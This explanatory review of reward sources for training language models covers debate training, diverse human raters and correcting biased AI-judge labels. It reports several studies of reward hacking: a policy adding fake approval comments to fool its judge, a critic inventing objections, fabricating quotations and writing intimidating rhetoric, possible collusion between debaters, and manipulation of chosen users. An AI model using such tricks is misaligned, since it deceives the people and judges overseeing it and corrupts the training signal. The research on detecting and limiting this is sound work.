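TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and a judge accepts 90% of all answers at random. It accepts 630 correct answers and 270 wrong ones, and rejects 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. It agrees with the answer key 66% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because TP × TN (630 × 30) equals FP × FN (270 × 70).

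The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed level for much longer under debate.

In the baseline, Alice learned the crude trick of adding comments that imitated the judge or Bob approving the solution. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

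In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. In how many orders could the secretary type the rest? Alice answered 128, which assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 next. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. The solution then continued with remarks such as "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it.

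Tricks like this work on almost any problem, which may be why policies learn them so easily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. The gap in reward was far smaller for the policy trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

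Under debate, Alice did not develop the baseline's habits, though in some solutions it still took shortcuts or declared a problem flawed. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression using a value that no valid set of numbers could produce. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against Alice. In another, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Bob's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training Bob rarely did, because agreeing with Alice usually meant losing.

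### The 45% figure

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for training on the answer key. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Because the gap is small, small errors change this share a lot. The answer-key figure comes from a single run. If that method's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of the reported 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If debate's own peak were at its lower end, 73.69%, the share would be 23%. These intervals are probably too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

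Whether accuracy holds after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore safer than one that reaches a similar level and then declines.

Some of this stability could reflect slower learning. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions, so the same number of steps changed Alice less than in the baseline. But slower learning alone would probably have delayed the baseline's peak without raising it, and debate's peak was higher. The researchers also played earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Alice showed no consistent improvement after about 40% of the run, so accuracy had probably levelled off and was not still rising towards a peak.

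### Weaker judges and an extra round

To test debate with a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. They also tried a longer debate in which Alice answers Bob's critique before the judge decides. The policy gamed the weakened judge fastest in the baseline. Ordinary debate held up better, and debate with a rebuttal held up best. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the rebuttal had not helped.

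The arguments were poor. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, and Alice's first answers improved.

Kenton and colleagues write that gaming gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their weakened judge was both worse at judging and further behind Alice, so their experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Wang tried to separate them in the small runs on grade-school maths. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over a 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the smaller judge fell for its policy's wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. How thoroughly a policy fooled its judge depended more clearly on the judge's ability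 to tell right answers from wrong ones than on its advantage over the policy. Nearly all of Wang's judges were larger than the policies, so the result may not carry over to Google's setting, where the judge was behind the policy.

A critic can also help a judge when neither is trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairings, adding a critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of correct answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. A developer can test for both problems before training. Rebuttals made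 no measurable difference in this study, which is some reason to doubt that extra rounds of debate help in general.

### When the critic games the judge

The Google results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, correct and incorrect solutions receive about the same reward, so training does little to favour the correct ones.

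Adding an opponent therefore leaves the judge's weaknesses in place and gives a second model an incentive to exploit them. The opponent also has the advantage of replying to a finished solution. The judge may accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

The remedy was to penalise Bob for every word over a limit of 50, 100 or 150. Accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will lead the players to game the judge unless developers restrict them.

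Bob can reason privately at any length but has to fit the objection into 150 words. That is enough to point out that an equation has only one real root, but it may not be enough to explain a subtle gap in a long proof, and a judge that can't follow the objection may side with Alice. Raising the limit would let the critic explain more difficult errors, but would also let it overwhelm the judge with text.

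A more knowledgeable critic might not solve this. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob on fixed solutions. Bob became fairly good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn how to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

### A similar experiment with a worse critic

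In a concurrent study, Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in much the same game, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. The solver's accuracy improved, and it improved more than when the solver trained against the judge without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

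Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to the difficulty of the task. A model that has already mastered its task can gain little except by becoming more persuasive. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which handicapped it artificially. Google used harder problems and more capable models, so both players still had mathematics to learn.

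The word limit seems at least as likely an explanation. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as Google's Bob, and when Google set no limit, its critic failed in a similar way. Rerunning the Qwen experiment with a 150-word limit would help separate the two explanations.

In both studies, the solver improved even though the critic argued dishonestly. This dishonesty may be acceptable when only the solver's answers are used. But false objections can do lasting damage if they succeed more often against one kind of correct answer than against others. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, policies stopped naming the capitals of former states after a judge had consistently rejected such answers. A critic that could reliably persuade the judge with one false objection might have the same effect.

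### Whether one model can oppose itself

Only the judge's verdict sets the reward, so Bob is not strictly a reviewer. Bob helps by pointing out errors that the judge would otherwise miss. But Bob and Alice are the same model, so Bob may make the same mistake that led Alice to a wrong answer.

Studies of models that check answers suggest that this is a real problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judging answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even in a new conversation that did not reveal who had written the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were similarly lenient towards solutions from their own model family. The more alike the solver's and the checker's own solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking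 their own solutions and most from a checker in another family.

Reviews by a single model still vary. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that reviewers reported and found that reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%. Another review by that model can therefore find new defects, although part of the difference may be chance rather than knowledge missing from the first review.

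The checkers in these studies had no reason to prefer rejection, whereas Bob earns reward only when the judge sides against Alice, which counteracts the leniency. A model that would approve its own solution when asked for a neutral opinion may find the mistake when it has to attack the solution. But the incentive can't supply missing knowledge. If the model believes a false theorem, Bob has no accurate objection to make and can only bluff, and the judge, also a Gemini model, might believe the same theorem. One model in two roles therefore offers more variety than two copies doing the same job, but less than two reviewers with different knowledge.

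A critic from another company might do better, but there is little evidence for this. In Google's preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by selecting those that did best with a weaker judge. Adding a critic reduced gaming of the judge on programming and formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques rather than typical ones made no significant difference.

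Both findings could be right, because selecting among existing solutions can't reveal a trick that a policy would discover only after training on many problems. During training, Alice can gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while a critic that also trains can adapt. Neither study trained Alice together with a critic from a different model family, which would directly test whether different knowledge helps.

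The two players might also cooperate to mislead the judge. Their rewards always add up to 1, so they cannot both gain by doing this, but a model with goals of its own might do it anyway. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides are trying to win. In a mild test of this risk, the researchers instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Early in training, one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The reward soon outweighed the instruction, and Alice reached about the usual peak accuracy. A goal learned in earlier training might be harder to override than an instruction in the prompt.

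### Questions without an answer key

Mathematics suits debate because Bob can often settle the matter by pointing to a wrong line, which the judge can check. It is harder to settle whether an essay is well written or advice is tactful, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble there telling sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones.

Even in mathematics, the experiment tested only final answers. Alice can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and Bob can then truthfully point out the error even though her answer is correct. To know that the answer was still right, the judge would have to solve the problem without help, which removes much of the advantage of having a critic.

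Debates about contested facts are a step closer to matters of judgment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged such claims more accurately after reading a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer only half the time. AI judges that imitated particular people were even more accurate, at 78.5% compared with 70.1% for the human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. If a weak AI judge won't change its mind, the critic gains nothing by being right.

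These claims had correct answers, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, for which nobody could calculate the judge's accuracy. If models argue better for what they already believe, debate should favour the truth where their beliefs are accurate. On questions of value, it could instead favour the model's existing opinions, even if the same model argued both sides.

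Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks by training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. That would reveal arguments that fool only the weaker judge. But an argument that persuades both judges for the same bad reason would still look like an improvement. A test of debate on matters of judgment therefore also needs people whose assessments do not depend on either model.

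## Recruiting human raters who differ

One reason to recruit human raters who differ is fairness, since a narrow group may teach a model to suit people like themselves. Another is that a varied group might be harder to game, because a trick that works on some raters may fail on others. Writers often treat these as one claim, but a group can mirror a country's population perfectly and still fall for the same trick. Nearly all the evidence so far is about fairness.

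### How much groups disagree

For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues asked 96 people in the United States and India to judge 990 conversations with a chatbot. Forty of them rated each conversation, answering 24 questions about whether the last reply was safe. In about a quarter of the conversations, the votes split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 on each side. Developers seldom collect more than five ratings per conversation. If a developer asks three people from a group split like this, all three will agree 25–30% of the time, and the developer will see no sign of a dispute.

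American raters agreed with one another more than with Indian raters. Women's judgments resembled each other and differed significantly from men's. The paper's abstract also reports significant differences between raters from the two recruitment platforms, but its results section reports that these differences were not statistically significant.

Some disagreement comes from individual raters changing their answers, not from differences between groups. The team repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

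For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants start their own conversations, whereas safety raters all see the same ones. They encouraged participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English and worked through one online platform.

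Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. The model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole slightly better than the one chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans, but it suited non-white participants worse. American participants picked even the most popular model first only 45% of the time, although it had at most three rivals.

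In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, picked the better action in a series of scenarios. Their choices were consistent across nationality, age and gender.

### When the answers are all alike

The largest of these collections comes from Meta. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gathered 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. They first found a problem that recruiting more raters would not solve.

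In a survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and individualist values, and the range of their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

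Raters can choose only between the answers in front of them. Suppose a grieving user would like a reply that draws on their faith, but all four candidates are secular. Whichever the user picks, the label won't record that wish. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards particular values using the original PRISM answers, with an AI judge choosing the answer closer to each value. The trained models beat the original models at only about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, and the win rates rose to around 70–90%. Alignment tampering involves a similar gap in the data.

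### Training on one group or another

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings wrote slightly more toxic replies than those trained on women's. This gap was about a seventh of the reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so the comparison between groups depends on how it rates toxicity.

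Raters within each group often disagreed, with agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Recruiting by gender or politics is therefore a rough way to find people who judge differently.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Keeping every rating leaves about three times as many training examples as averaging, which leaves one label per reply. The extra examples probably do not explain the whole advantage over voting, because averaging did nearly as well without them.

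Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a method for choosing citizens' assemblies to select raters. They drew a panel of 145 by lot from 1,394 PRISM raters, using quotas to match American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They trained one model on the panel's choices and another on those of all the raters. GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers better fitted 75 principles drawn up by about 1,000 Americans, and it chose the panel's model 61.8% of the time.

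Representation may not be the main reason the panel's model did better. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on all the raters, weighting each by the chance of being drawn for a panel. They proved that this method has the same objective, on average, as training on a panel, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. The panel's model was also trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the full-pool model was trained on each of its 57,750 twice. Shortening the panel's training did not change the ranking, but the researchers drew only one panel and did not compare its 145 raters with 145 chosen at random. Only 56 of the panel's raters were in the United States.

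### What pooling does with disagreement

Suppose that 70% of the raters in group A and 20% of those in group B approve a pleasing but false answer, while 55% of each group approves an honest one. The table gives the scores under three ways of combining the groups. The last column gives the scores if group B shares most of group A's weakness, so that 60% of its raters approve the false answer.

| Rule | Honest answer | False answer | False answer, shared weakness |
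|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 80% group A, 20% group B | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Equal weight for each group | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| Approval in the lowest group | 55% | 20% | 60% |

When the two groups have different weaknesses, the false answer wins in the 80/20 pool and loses under the other two rules. The result in a mixed pool changes when group A makes up 70% of the raters, so adding a few people from group B would not change it. When the groups share a weakness, the false answer wins under every rule, however much they differ in other ways.

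A standard reward model cannot apply the second or third rule, because it doesn't know which group a label came from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. With enough data, and with every pair equally likely to come up for comparison, the ranking follows

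B(x) = average over the other responses y of P(x preferred to y)

This rule ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. To use invented numbers, if mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each, the average user gains 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

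Under Borda counting, adding a third response can also change which of two responses gets the higher reward. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Most raters prefer X to Y. But X wins an average of 60% of its comparisons, while Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. Y therefore gets the higher reward, but without Z, X would. In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes all three responses, so its weaker answers can affect which of its better ones gets the higher reward.

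The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 who like X pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 40% and X wins.

A single score can hide how much people disagree about an answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate how ten people would split between the two answers in each of 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several.

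### Whether variety stops gaming

A direct test would train one policy on judgments from a uniform group of people and another on the same number of judgments from a varied group. It would continue both runs well past the point where quality peaks and check the answers against ground truth. No published experiment appears to have done this. The experiments by Ali and by Sana and their colleagues measured toxicity, emotional awareness and fit with public principles, not reward hacking.

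The closest evidence from human labels comes from a test by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They used Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each reply, to reflect disagreement. Judging replies by the bottom of that range cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not train a policy against this reward model, so nobody knows how long the protection would last. The raters also differed in the question they had answered, and not necessarily in their backgrounds.

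Other evidence is less direct. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward wherever three simulated annotators disagree. One of them is designed to score close to the truth, which a developer would need to verify in real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several AI evaluators learned tricks that worked on all of them, and its reward rose while its accuracy in mathematics fell. The persuasion results from Hackenburg and colleagues are another reason to doubt that a demographic mix alone gives much protection.

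The case for recruiting varied raters is strong in principle when groups make different mistakes, but it has not been tested for groups recruited by nationality, age or politics. A developer could learn a lot cheaply by showing different groups the same false answers and comparing which ones each group accepts.

### Vetoes, bland answers and noise

The lowest-group rule gives every group a veto, although it looks best in the table. Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B approve a true but unwelcome answer, and half of each group approves a vague one. The true answer wins 78% to 50% in the 80/20 pool and 60% to 50% with equal weights, but it loses 30% to 50% under the lowest-group rule. A policy trained under that rule would learn to avoid saying anything that one group dislikes. People notice such evasion, and PRISM participants gave lower scores to replies that refused to engage.

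Splitting raters into many groups also makes the lowest score unreliable. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 350 conversations for which the researchers sought about ten American raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. If an answer's true approval were 55% in every group, the lowest measured approval would still average about 30% by chance, so the rule would often choose between answers by luck.

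In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Páez Franco (2024) tested how much conflicting feedback harms training. The simulated tasks were swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk. A program labelled the better attempt in each pair according to the true reward, then reversed some of the labels. Reversing 25% of them significantly worsened the results for the spacecraft and the robot. It also worsened the results for the pendulum, except when the pairs chosen for labelling were those the model being trained was most uncertain about.

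The thesis involved no people and reversed labels at random, so it studies noise rather than disagreement between groups, which is about particular things. Still, a varied pool of raters can weaken the signal in the same way. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the better response's lead, and measuring the smaller lead equally well takes roughly four times as many labels. Páez Franco had to limit the number of labels to save computing. Aouad and colleagues still gained from adding comparisons despite heavier noise, so the harm may largely be the need for more labels.

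One way to contain that cost is to use a varied panel only for culturally sensitive items. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests using a model to pick out those items, but warns against letting models stand in for people from other cultures. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) supports that warning with content-moderation data in which models matched one group's judgments least well, even though that group had supplied the most annotators. The mismatch was nearly the same size for models from different companies.

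### Whose judgment counts

In the invented example, the weights determine whether the policy learns to say something false. A developer who hires whoever signs up has also chosen weights, without knowing what they are.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, defend diverse feedback on ethical and epistemic grounds. They argue that a model should not impose a few people's outlook on everyone else. They also argue that people's social position affects what they notice, and that comparing different views exposes errors that no single view reveals. For example, primatologists long explained social hierarchies by what male animals did, and recognized the active role of females only when more women entered the field.

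González Barman and colleagues argue that nobody can keep moral and political values entirely out of judgments about what is true, because deciding whether there is enough evidence to accept a claim means weighing the harm of being wrong. This is their reply to the objection that such values have no place in those judgments. They also hold that an open discussion among people with different values can still produce objective results.

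That reply suits science better than it suits RLHF. Scientists answer one another's arguments, whereas raters usually work alone and never see anyone else's reasons. The women who changed primatology did it by persuading their colleagues. If someone had merely pooled their opinions with everyone else's, the majority would have outvoted them and kept the old explanation.

The right weights also depend on the kind of question. On questions of fact, the raters who can spot the false answer should count for more, whatever their share of the population, and an answer key can help identify them. Questions of value have no answer key, so a developer could weight people by population, give each group an equal say, or favour those with most at stake, such as the low-income students in the grant example. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some people's position gives them more authority to say what counts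 as harm, and recommend being open about disagreements before combining them. Quotas do not solve this problem because, as Sana and colleagues concede, demographic traits are imperfect proxies for values.

Padmakumar and colleagues question whether anyone should combine preferences at all, and suggest adapting models to particular people or communities. The 45% figure from PRISM supports their view, since no single model suited most people. But personalising a model requires information about its user, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues, such information let a policy single out the users it could manipulate.

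Other critics object to relying on preferences at all. People sometimes want things that are bad for them or for others, and a panel of people who enjoy flattery will reward it, however representative the panel is. One alternative is to ask the public for rules. The 75 principles came from Americans who proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Voting on a rule lets people consider flattery in general before they see a flattering answer. But a reviewer must still apply the rule to each answer, and a policy can learn to fool that reviewer too.

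## Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels cost far more than AI labels, so developers who want both usually buy a few human labels and many AI ones. In their 2024 study, Bansal and colleagues paid about $100 for roughly 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 and $720 for 2,000 by people. Each human comparison cost $0.36, about 180 times the $0.002 cost of an AI one.

Human labels still cost far more than AI labels. Lambert's textbook on RLHF puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than $0.01. The 100,000 GPT-4 judgments in *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000, or $0.04 each.

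When human labels are scarce, they are more useful for measuring how the AI judge goes wrong than for pooling with its labels. A pool of 50,000 AI labels and 2,000 human ones keeps almost all of the AI judge's biases, because less than 4% of the labels come from people.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, train a policy on a small set and a large set of response pairs. An AI judge compares the two responses in each pair in both sets. People also compare those in the small set, so each pair there has both a human and an AI label.

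In an invented example, a developer wants to know how often people would prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge picks the longer one in 62% of 50,000 pairs. On another 2,000 pairs, the judge picks it 63% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 9 points, so the corrected figure is 62 − 9 = 53%. Pooling the 50,000 AI labels with the 2,000 human ones would give 61.7%.

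Training depends on more than one percentage, so Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. They use direct preference optimization, where the loss on a pair falls as the policy becomes more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other. The corrected loss is

average AI loss on the large set − average of w × (AI loss − human loss) on the small set

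The AI loss is calculated from the judge's label, and the human loss from the person's. When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero, so the pair adds no correction.

The weight w is needed because the human-labelled responses may come from a different model than the policy. Suppose the judge has a bias of 30 points on pairs that contain a list and none on other pairs. Lists appear in 10% of the human-labelled pairs but in 40% of the pairs the policy writes. An unweighted average over the human-labelled pairs gives a bias of 3 points, but the average bias on the policy's pairs is 12. Weighting each pair with a list by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each other pair by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, gives the correct 12 points. In practice these ratios are unknown, so Xia and colleagues estimate them with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets.

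The method assumes that both sets contain the same kinds of prompts and that the human-labelled set includes every kind of response that matters. If none of the human-labelled responses contain lists, for example, no weighting can reveal the judge's bias towards lists. This version also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but a second version, which estimates win rates directly, does not.

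The correction assumes that the human labels are right, and this is the assumption that matters most for reward hacking. It removes errors that the judge makes and people do not. If the judge and the people both overrate a false answer that sounds confident, their labels match, the bracketed term is zero, and the error stays in the reward.

### Results against pooled labels

Xia and colleagues tested the method on positive film reviews, summaries and dialogue. They gave each AI judge a deliberate bias towards the first response, longer summaries, or text to which it assigned a high probability. In place of humans, a separate sentiment model supplied the trusted labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue. The biased judges agreed with these labels only 63–67% of the time. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover one model's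 preferences from another's biased labels.

In the main runs, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat a fixed comparison, which was the starting model's text for reviews and responses from the dataset for the other two tasks.

| Task and evaluator | Pooled labels | Corrected labels | Trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
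| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction beat pooling every time and closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to a policy trained only on trusted labels. GPT-6 Luna had no part in the training, so the gains don't come only from matching Haiku's judgments. On summaries judged by Haiku, correcting with 10% trusted labels scored 73.4%, compared with 72.5% for pooling with 30%. The dialogue gains are small relative to their margins of error of about 2 points, and each figure comes from a single trained policy.

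The version that estimates win rates directly was less dependable. When 30% of the summary labels were trusted, its policy had a win rate of 63.5% as judged by GPT-6 Luna, against 68.8% for the matching policy trained on pooled labels. With 20% trusted labels, adding a term based only on those labels raised the win rate as judged by Haiku from 69.8% to 75.8%. Xia and colleagues point out that this term also halves the effective drift penalty, so the extra human information may not explain all of the improvement.

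The main comparison leaves out an important baseline, a policy trained only on the trusted 20% of labels. It is fairly easy to beat a policy trained on a pool full of biased labels, and a developer who has already paid for human labels needs to know whether adding AI labels produces a better policy than using the human labels alone.

### When human labels alone are more precise

In the invented example, they could make things worse. The 2,000 human labels alone give an estimate of 54%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

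√(0.54 × 0.46 / 2,000) = 1.11 points

The precision of the corrected figure depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose they agree on 63% of pairs, as Bansal and colleagues found for summaries. They then disagree on 740 of the 2,000. In 460 of those only the judge picks the longer answer, and in 280 only people do. The 9-point bias is the small difference between these two large numbers, so chance affects it a lot. The standard error of the corrected figure is

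√((0.37 − 0.09²) / 2,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 50,000) = 1.36 points

The developer has added 50,000 labels and got a less precise answer. With these percentages, the corrected answer would be more precise than one from the human labels alone only if agreement were above about 75%.

The remedy is to give the AI labels less weight. The corrected estimate can be written as

54% + λ × (62% − 63%)

The bracket compares the judge's verdicts on the two sets. The judge picked the longer answer slightly less often in the large set, which suggests that the 2,000 pairs contain slightly too many appealing long answers. With λ = 1, this is the full correction, 53%. With λ = 0, it ignores the AI labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the value that minimises the standard error:

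λ = Cov(human, AI) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(AI))

Here n is 2,000 and N is 50,000. The covariance, which measures how much the human and AI labels vary together, is about 0.06, and the variance of the AI labels is 0.23, so λ is about 0.25. The estimate becomes 53.75%, with a standard error of 1.08 percentage points. With the best λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

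The gain is still tiny, equal to that from about 126 more human labels. Those would have cost $45 at 2024 prices, while the AI labels cost about $100. Buying 10,000 AI labels instead of 50,000 would have achieved most of the same gain. The table changes only how often the judge and people agree.

| Agreement | Human labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 63% | 2,126 |
| 80% | about 3,070 |
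| 90% | about 5,400 |

A better judge therefore helps much more than additional labels from a poor one. Training involves a separate estimate for each kind of response, and AI labels may help more on the kinds where the judge is reliable.

### A limit on what corrections can save

However many AI labels a developer buys, they can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. Dorner and colleagues proved this for estimates of how often a model's answers are right, when the labelled answers are a random sample and the estimate must be free of bias. They then proved that if the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. In that case, the AI labels can at best double the value of the human ones.

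Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, so the judge makes 100 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. Half of its 200 rejections are then false alarms. For this judge the formula gives 1.8, so 1,000 human labels combined with its verdicts would be as useful as at most 1,800 human labels alone.

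In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible reduction in human labels stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker model. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any reduction, since even a judge that accepts most answers at random can agree with human labels often.

Dorner and colleagues also describe ways around the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises from two to four. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Choosing which answers people check, instead of sampling them at random, can also help. Their theorem is about measurement, but the same problem arises in training whenever a policy becomes better at its task than its judge is at judging it.

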